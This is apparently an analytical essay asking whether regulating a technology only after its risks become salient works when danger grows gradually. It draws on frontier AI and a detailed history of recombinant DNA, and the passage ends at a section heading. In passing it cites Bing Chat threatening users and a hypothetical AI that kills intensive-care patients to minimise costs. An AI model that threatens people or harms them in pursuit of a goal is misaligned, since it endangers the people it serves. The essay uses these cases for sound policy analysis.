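# Does waiting until risks become salient work for technologies without a sharp danger threshold?

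## The strategy of waiting for visible danger

People usually learn what a new technology is good for well before they learn what harm it does. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes a typical pattern in which the benefits are concrete and immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. Industrial countries have mostly responded with a waiting strategy, pursuing a technology's benefits and restricting it only once its dangers are salient, meaning vivid enough to move people who can act on them. Few governments announce this as a policy, but it is the default because regulators generally presume that research and products may go ahead until someone gives a compelling reason to stop them.

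Waiting for visible danger is easiest to defend when people can tell at what point a technology becomes dangerous. Several biotechnologies never had such a point because their danger grew gradually, and the danger from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) seems to be growing in the same way.

Waiting differs from ignoring a risk because a government that waits expects trouble, pays someone to look for it and intends to act when it appears. The two can still look identical from outside for some years. Precaution, by contrast, means restricting a technology before anyone has shown harm. San Francisco put a version into law in 2003, under which "lack of full scientific certainty about cause and effect" does not excuse the city from acting against serious or irreversible threats. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote and criticize the ordinance in *Risk and Safety*.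 They argue that it assumes the restriction itself harms nobody's health, when regulators should have to find out whether that is true.

### Sharp and gradual danger

A technology has a sharp danger threshold if there is an identifiable step at which it stops being tolerably safe. For example, a nuclear chain reaction in enriched uranium grows only above a certain mass of the metal. Physicists can calculate that mass in advance for a given shape and purity, and a laboratory can forbid its staff to bring that much together.

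Danger is gradual when no single step marks its arrival. Car exhaust is a familiar case, since each additional car does a city no noticeable harm. By the 1950s, when Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to car emissions, the city was already full of cars. Parson says that "we put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and only then started to clean them up.

Danger can arrive suddenly even when a technology progresses smoothly. A worker who adds uranium to a stack one small piece at a time can still start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Harm can also grow gradually after a sudden invention, as millions of people slowly adopt it.

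Gradual danger only partly suits the waiting strategy. It leaves people more time to notice the danger but gives them no occasion to act, since each increment looks much like the last one, which did no visible damage.

### Salient to whom

The phrase "once the dangers are salient" leaves unclear who has to notice them. Experts, the public and the people with power to restrict a technology (usually governments, sometimes funders or company heads) can notice a danger at very different times. Climate change is the standard example of a long gap. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and by Parson's account they had confirmed that the effect could be large enough to matter two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. The gap was much shorter for damage to the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described in 1974 how chlorofluorocarbons, a family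 of industrial chemicals, could destroy ozone, and the issue became politically prominent soon afterwards.

Public alarm is a poor gauge of danger. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report surveys in which trust in institutions and political leanings predicted whether people thought a technology was safe better than knowledge of its hazards did. This held for professional risk assessors too. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened many people, but Parson puts the projected deaths from its radiation at zero. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Waiting for public alarm would have meant acting promptly on nuclear power and slowly on coal.

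Claims that "everyone knew" or "nobody knew" about a danger are nearly useless until we ask which people they refer to and whether those people could do anything about it.

### The case for waiting

The fullest defence of waiting is *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued that resilience is usually a better strategy for safety than anticipation. Anticipation means trying to predict harms and prevent them, while resilience means accepting that some harms will occur, learning from them and recovering.

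Part of the reason is that anticipation requires a regulator to know what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy would work without making things worse, and hardly anyone knows these things early in a technology's life. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) adds that possible harms are endless compared with those that have happened. A society that tries to guard against every possible harm uses up money and organisation that it will need when something unforeseen goes wrong.

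*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, applies similar reasoning to AI. Hanson expects many competing suppliers to sell systems of similar ability, with abilities rising gradually and people dealing with most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars where passengers were waiting, for example, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. Hanson argues that planning how to control AI far in advance is wasteful, because controlling a system has usually depended on detailed knowledge of how it works, and because money invested now will pay for much more analysis later. He grants that the argument weakens if progress in AI is unusually "lumpy", with one team's breakthrough suddenly putting its system far ahead of all others, but he finds that unlikely given the history of innovation.

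The taxi example is doing a lot of work. The failure shows at once, it hurts the firm that caused it, and the same firm can fix it by switching suppliers. Smog had none of those features, though cars improved gradually and came from competing makers. Smooth progress by itself therefore doesn't get Hanson to the conclusion. The harm also has to be visible and reversible, and to fall on someone in a position to respond. (Hanson's answer for harm to bystanders is liability insurance, which is reasonable for a crashed car and less so for damage that nobody can trace or pay for.)

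Early rules can also regulate the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that some rules decide which AI models need closer risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so these rules may now miss some of what they were meant to cover. Parson makes the same complaint about clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which small technical advances made easy to evade.

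Then there is the price of delay. Wildavsky thought that the steam engine would never have survived a demand for proof of safety. The benefits that people forgo include safety itself: *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pushes this kind of argument about as far as it will go. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability, and Bostrom's premise is that it could cure disease and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day without it. Take a remaining life expectancy of 40 years today and 1,400 years if the technology succeeds, and let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching now raises expected lifespan whenever

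(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If success added only 20 years, giving 60, the same sum would tolerate a risk of about 33 percent. The calculation also counts only people now alive and leaves out future generations, as Bostrom makes clear.

For many settings of Bostrom's model, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, while safety work reduces the risk. This advice depends on there being a recognisable moment to pause. In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that there may be no such moment, only a continuous process of advances and deployments, but expects the main considerations to apply anyway. Delay would probably still do harm, but the pause is harder to apply, because people who are already using a technology everywhere have no obvious point at which to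 stop.

Wildavsky's last argument is that "without error there is no learning." Scientists improve theories by finding where they fail, voters improve governments by voting them out, and engineers improve machines by running them. First models are rarely reliable, and if fear of accidents keeps them off the market, engineers have nothing to learn from when they design the second generation. On this view, technologies become safe because people survive and correct many small mistakes.

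He did not think this covered everything. The 1979 letter concedes that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's capacity to respond, and it recommends guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms. *Searching for Safety* likewise accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. These big exceptions amount to saying that trial and error works well when the errors are small. With gradual danger, it can be difficult to know how large the next error will be.

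### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the main objection to this strategy in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

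Entrenchment makes late control difficult. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, people arrange their lives around it, and firms and workers acquire an interest in keeping it. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". Where danger is gradual, that vagueness may describe the problem accurately, because entrenchment grows gradually alongside the danger and nobody can identify the last point at which acting would be easy.

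Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety policy and found that control often catches up with technology, so the dilemma is false if taken literally to mean that society can never control technology. Control worked best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with a known pollutant from a new kind of factory. It also worked well for civil aviation and nuclear power, though their builders put layers of redundant safeguards into the systems, which is closer to precaution than to waiting. Control came more slowly, and with more conflict, where scientists had to discover a new mechanism of harm, where the risk depended on how people chose to use a technology, or where the technology was hard to define. Parson puts synthetic biology and artificial intelligence in this last group. He counts late control as a success only if nature is "sufficiently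 forgiving", meaning that it doesn't collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted decisions to stay correctable. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units over a few huge ones, so that mistakes would be easy to undo, but he did not propose a general ban on new technology. Wildavsky, arguing from the opposite side, wanted a variety of energy sources and said he would limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry. The two men disagreed about how much to fear new technology, but both thought that learning late is safe when people can still change course.

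### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Bengio and colleagues call a recent form of the same problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, but a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

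Some politicians have concluded that evidence of harm should come before regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he and several members of Congress objected that it targeted future harms nobody had observed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever becoming available, because AI developers hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the product but published no report on what had gone wrong. Firms also have a legal motive to avoid writing dangers down, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it was destroyed during its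 tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with older ones. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The parallel shows that industries can exploit uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that any given call for evidence is insincere, since sometimes the evidence is thin.

Their more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge at fairly low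 cost. A defender of waiting could agree with nearly all of this, since it still allows restrictions to come late, as long as process rules are in place to gather evidence in the meantime.

### What to ask of each case

Arguments at this level of generality don't settle much, since each side can find technologies that fit. Histories of particular technologies are better evidence, provided that one asks the same things of each:

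- Who saw the danger first, and were they in a position to do anything about it?
- When did the danger become salient to experts, to the public and to governments?
- When did serious harm come, if it came? Serious harm means deaths or damage on the scale that restrictions exist to prevent, so near misses and small accidents don't count.
- When did a binding rule arrive? A binding rule has the backing of law or of conditions on funding, unlike voluntary guidance. Comparing its date with the date of serious harm gives a first indication of whether waiting left enough time.
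- What did the rule cost in lost benefits, delayed research or effort spent on a danger that turned out to be small?

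## What has to be true for waiting to work

Whether a government can safely wait depends largely on how fast the danger grows compared with how long a restriction takes to arrive. A restriction that takes four years can be early for a danger that grows slowly but far too late for one that grows quickly.

### The timing condition

Suppose that the danger from a technology doubles every *d* years. Governments notice it when it reaches a level *W*, and it causes serious harm when it reaches a higher level *H*. To get from *W* to *H* it has to double log₂(*H*/*W*) times. The lead time, meaning the time between a danger becoming salient and serious harm, is therefore

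*L* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*W*).

The response time *R* starts at the same moment and ends when an effective restriction is in place. Waiting works only if *L* is greater than *R*.

In a purely illustrative case, serious harm comes at eight times the level at which governments notice the danger (three doublings), and governments need four years to respond. If the danger doubles every five years, they have 15 years before serious harm and finish with 11 to spare. If it doubles every six months, they have only a year and a half. By the time their restriction takes hold, the danger has doubled five more times, to 32 times the level that causes serious harm.

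In practice nobody knows *H* beforehand, least of all when danger is gradual. Suppose instead that log₂(*H*/*W*) is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 6, so that serious harm might arrive together with the warning or only at 64 times the warning level. Waiting then succeeds whenever the number of doublings turns out larger than *R*/*d*. With the same four-year response:

| Danger doubles every | Lead time if *H*/*W* = 8 | Danger when the response arrives, if *H*/*W* = 8 | Chance that waiting works if *H* is unknown |
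|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 years | 0.2 × *H* | 87% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 2 × *H* | 33% |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 32 × *H* | 0% |

A four-year response to a danger that doubles every six months needs more than eight doublings, so the figure of zero depends on the assumption that no one gets more than six. Antibiotic resistance is an example of slow growth, and frontier AI is an example of fast growth.

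Speed also affects which preparations are most useful. Monitoring that reveals a danger at half the level adds one doubling time to the lead time, which is five years for the slow danger and six months for the fast one. Cutting a year from the response time gains a year in both cases. To make up the missing two and a half years by monitoring alone, governments facing the fast danger would have to notice it at one thirty-second of the level at which they notice it now. Drafting rules and training inspectors in advance looks more useful for the fast danger. Registration and incident reporting, which Casper and colleagues recommend, could help with both monitoring and response, because officials would see trouble sooner and would already know whom to regulate.

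If the clock starts when experts notice the danger, the response time has to include the years they spend persuading everyone else.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Defences can improve while the danger grows. If the danger doubles every six months but the level of danger society can withstand doubles every year, the gap closes by only one doubling a year, and the lead time in the example rises from 1.5 years to 3. Weak restrictions can also add time. A partial rule that arrives after one year and slows the danger to one doubling a year would extend the lead time from 1.5 years to 2. Neither is enough if the response takes four years, though both together might be.

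Waiting is less likely to work when danger grows in sudden jumps. One large advance can raise it from below *W* to above *H*, leaving no lead time even if growth had been slow on average.

The arithmetic also treats danger as observable, but people observe only the harm done so far. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If a danger does almost no damage until it is large, *W* is close to *H* and better statistics on past damage won't help much.

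### Harm that people can survive and explain

Even with enough time, waiting can fail if the first visible harm is already serious, because *W* then equals *H*. The harm also has to stop when people stop using the technology, as it does with a dangerous factory machine but not with an organism that has begun to spread in the wild.

People also have to find out what went wrong. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that it had probably started at a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They understood the components well enough to correct the design, and six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the moon did so. By contrast, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, AI developers in 2025 mostly retrained a misbehaving model until the behaviour became rare, without learning what had caused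 it.

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. A real investigation might go faster, but the hypothetical case shows that even when many people die, the cause need not be obvious.

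### What makes a warning shot work

A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger while doing far less harm than the danger could. Writers on AI policy have tried to work out when such an event would lead to effective action, and most of their conditions apply to other technologies as well:

- The event has to be likely, and it has to come while prevention is still possible.
- It has to make a strong impression. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 did no physical damage, but Americans queued for petrol and the White House stepped in.
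- It has to be sudden enough that people don't get used to it by degrees.
- It has to surprise the people whose minds need changing.
- Those people have to connect it with the technology.
- They have to conclude that they want less of the technology, or want it under tighter control. They may conclude the opposite. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, AI companies might say that they must hurry to build better AI for defence against pandemics.
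- Somebody has to have a workable response ready.

Gradual danger does badly on suddenness and surprise. A cyberattack somewhat worse than last year's is roughly what everybody expected.

Elmore argues that whether an event works as a warning depends mostly on what people believe beforehand. On this account, it works if people already know that it would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly when it happens and can see what to do next. A reader's comment beneath the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. A promise to act after a warning shot therefore commits someone to very little unless they say what would count as one.

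*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments are often reactive by design and find it hard to justify regulating a risk that is still abstract. Campaigners have a much easier request to make after an incident, because they can ask governments to respond to a failure that everyone has seen. I think incidents probably do make action easier, but mainly for people who had already decided what to ask for.

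### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied the same problem for longer under the name of focusing events. John Kingdon, who coined the term in 1984, argued that statistics about a worsening problem often fail to move officials without a push from a crisis, a disaster or a personal experience. Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition so that researchers could measure these events. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw.

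Some disasters draw a great deal of attention and change the law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention but seldom change American policy, because opposing groups promote rival accounts of the problem.

A danger that builds up over years may never produce an event of this kind. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, 2021) classifies outbreaks by how quickly cases accumulate and how long the effects last. Where cases accumulate slowly, indicators such as case counts have to draw attention instead. They can succeed. H5N1 bird flu persisted at a low level for years, and American policymakers used the time to revise how they would manage a health emergency and who would be liable for vaccines. These measures prepared the country for a pandemic but did little to make one less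 likely.

COVID-19 had far more force. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that the laws paid for relief, testing and care, but none aimed to prevent another pandemic. Writing during the crisis, they thought deeper reforms were likely to follow. Internationally, little deeper reform has followed. The World Health Assembly has since adopted the Pandemic Agreement, but Chatham House, a policy institute in London, judges that it leaves critical guidance missing or non-binding.

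Crises speed up existing institutions but rarely create new ones. Chatham House compares the pandemic with crises that did change how governments work. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the major economies all suffered bank failures at once, experts understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in a day and demanded payment, led Britain to centralise its response to cyber crises. The attack produced few international rules because no international body had jurisdiction.

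These reforms succeeded, but the waiting strategy has to meet a higher standard because the harm done before reform also counts. The financial crisis destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values before the new banking rules arrived. The precedent therefore offers little reassurance about a danger whose first disaster might be irreversible.

Public attention also fades. If officials have no proposal ready while people are watching, they may have to wait for the next disaster, so a delay of months in drafting can add years to the response. Attention may be getting harder to win, too. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study whose abstract appeared in May 2026, used Google searches to measure interest in 18 hurricanes and found significantly less interest during and after the COVID-19 pandemic than before. Each period included only six storms, so differences between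 the storms might explain part of the drop.

### The value of keeping options open

Acting too early can also be a mistake. Economists compare it with acting too late using a method that goes back to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Economists who use this method often advise "waiting", by which they mean not taking an irreversible step until more is known. This is closer to precaution than to the waiting strategy, which means taking the step and waiting to restrict it.

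*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It shows that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) uses a two-period model to explain why. Let *B*(1) be the value of a developed site in the second period and *B*(0) its value if left alone. A planner who waits and learns the truth can expect E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}], the average of the better choice in each case. The expected value of deciding now is max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]}, the better of the two averages, which is never larger. The difference is the option value of leaving the site alone.

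For example, suppose a developed valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 more than a wild one or 80 less. Development gains 10 on average, so a planner working from averages builds at once. A planner who can wait until the value is known builds only in the good case and expects to gain 50. Waiting one period is therefore worth 40 more than building at once, and building early makes sense only if the first period's income exceeds 40.

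Fisher stresses that the option has value only because the planner learns something in the meantime and remains free to build afterwards. The argument is weaker for new technologies than for valleys because the planner may not learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Wildavsky held that people learn about machines by running them. If that is the only way to learn, the planner learns nothing by waiting and the option value disappears. For most technologies, knowledge probably comes partly with time and partly from use, and small trials can supply some of it without committing everybody.

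Restrictions can also be hard to undo. The OECD points out that a policy's costs may be irreversible, as when it requires equipment that can't be used for anything else. A research team that breaks up under a ban may not come back together. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can mean losing an opportunity altogether.

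A rough inequality covers both mistakes. Let *C* be the benefits lost by restricting early, *K* the serious harm, *p* the chance that the technology would cause such harm if nobody restricted it, and *q* the chance that a later response would come too late. If an early restriction prevents the harm completely and a timely later one does too, restricting early is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *K* > *C*.

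Suppose, again for illustration, that *p* is 10 percent, and take *q* from the timing model with *H* unknown. Acting early is then the better bet only if the harm would be more than 75 times the lost benefits for a danger that doubles every five years, 15 times for one that doubles every year, and 10 times for one that doubles every six months. Faster growth strengthens the case for acting early, but if the harm would be only five times the lost benefits, waiting is the better bet even when the response is certain to be late.

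### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the disaster strikes at a random date. Sectors using it at that point suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them cannot switch back. A planner should let a sector adopt when

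*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *S*.

Here *G* is the extra output today, *μ* the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, *η* the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *S* the discounted loss if it does. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so the planner gradually admits more sectors, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest.

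In their example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would get stuck with it, and damages would range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Faster progress also moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it.

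The result depends on damages being large. If damages are smaller than what the new technology produces, faster progress makes faster adoption optimal. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more or add to the risk. Faster adoption can also be optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

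Two other assumptions matter for gradual danger. The first is that the yearly chance of disaster stays fixed while the technology improves. This makes years without a disaster good evidence of safety, and after 20 of them the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the chance of disaster instead grows with the technology's abilities, safe years with a weak version are much poorer evidence about a strong one. The second assumption is that sectors that can switch back do so immediately. Governments take years to respond, and allowing for that delay would favour even slower adoption.

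In the model, private firms adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Besides taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman propose keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors adopt it freely. This gives up fewer benefits than a general ban, but it requires regulators to know in advance which uses are the most dangerous.

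## Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops: alarm before any harm

To keep a technology out of its most dangerous uses, people have to rank its uses by danger before anyone is harmed. Molecular biologists tried to do this for recombinant DNA in 1975. Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces into one molecule. A bacterium that takes up the molecule copies it whenever it divides, so its descendants carry the foreign genes and can often make the proteins those genes encode.

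The recombinant DNA episode is the standard example of experts acting early on a danger. No serious harm followed, but it is hard to show that their early action was the reason.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and about ten years earlier researchers had found it in polio vaccine given to millions of people. Berg also planned to move the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, learned of the plan when Berg's student Janet Mertz took a course there, and he telephoned Berg in June to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima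 condition", because one of the viruses in laboratory use might cause cancer in people.

Berg at first dismissed the worry, but then consulted colleagues and friends and dropped the *E. coli* step a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). He stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, though he had not concluded that the experiment was dangerous.

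For the next two years the alarm stayed among molecular biologists. About 100 scientists met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed had caused cancer in people. Some already resented the consequences of caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who said that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress, and that people who believed in controlling cancer ought "to accept some risk."

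The work then became much easier because Mertz had found in 1972 that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA. These ends attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, at two Californian universities, used EcoRI to join plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and put the joined plasmids into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, somebody exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." On the last morning, the remaining participants discussed the hazards for about half an hour and voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who had chaired the conference, warned the Academy's president of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

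The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a new host. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that postponement might prevent some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

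EcoRI gave these scientists an occasion to act, which gradual danger rarely does. A class of experiments went from awkward to easy within about a year, and a room full of experts heard the news on the same afternoon. Nobody knew whether this sudden gain in capability also brought a sudden increase in danger. The worried scientists were also unusually well placed to respond, because the experiments they wanted to stop were mostly their own or their colleagues'.

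### Matching containment to estimated risk

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, returned to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. They disagreed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the categorical restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third day, lawyers explained what might happen if a laboratory worker fell ill and sued, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later that year, thought this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it.

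The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible:

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
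| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce an organism causing severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot grow elsewhere |

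Even laboratories with the best facilities available were to put off experiments involving DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

The weakened bacteria were the conference's main technical idea. Walls and filters depend on people following procedures, whereas a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory stays relatively harmless even if someone drops the flask. The later NIH rules for such strains said that, on average, no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside. Even under this demanding standard, spilling a millilitre of dense culture, which can hold around a billion bacteria, could leave about ten survivors.

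All these rankings were guesses. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to raise or lower the rankings as they learned more. For example, they ranked mammalian DNA as riskier than DNA from fish or insects because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). This report counts the guidelines as a binding rule because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. The guidelines did not bind companies, which followed them voluntarily.

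Counting from the New Hampshire conference, the first binding rule took 20 months and the full guidelines took three years. The experiments that looked riskiest were on hold for part of that time. Hardly any technology has gone from expert alarm to enforceable limits so quickly.

### Public alarm and the return to looser rules

The public became alarmed only after the experts had acted. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop the research at Harvard, warning that "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." Time's *Doomsday* reported that Harvard and MIT agreed to pause their P3 work while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none became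 law. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all of the research.

The controversy led the biologist Thomas Maniatis to leave Harvard for a more secure laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, and led others to go abroad, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Fredrickson estimated that it took up a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978, as quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he would raise the alarm again, he said he didn't know.

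By then the scientists had reason to think that they had overestimated the danger. The molecular biologists who designed the rules had consulted few experts on infection. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists reviewed the evidence on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Biologists had been growing it since the 1920s, and it was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Some of this evidence had been available at Asilomar in 1975. Two British researchers had presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 seldom passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one working group had made similar calculations, but the participants had too little time to absorb them. If more bacteriologists had attended, the scientists might have revised their view of the danger two years earlier.

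Loosening the rules was slower than imposing them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson admits that the guidelines needed revision within six months but contained no procedure for it. The NIH's committee began revising them in January 1977, but the new version took effect only on 2 January 1979, after hearings, an environmental impact assessment and a review by the health department's lawyers. It exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and made later changes easier. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some had become exercises for high-school students.

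The option-value argument in the previous section favours precautions that are easy to reverse. The NIH rules could be reversed, but only after research had advanced for two and a half years under limits that many researchers no longer believed in.

### What the absence of harm can show

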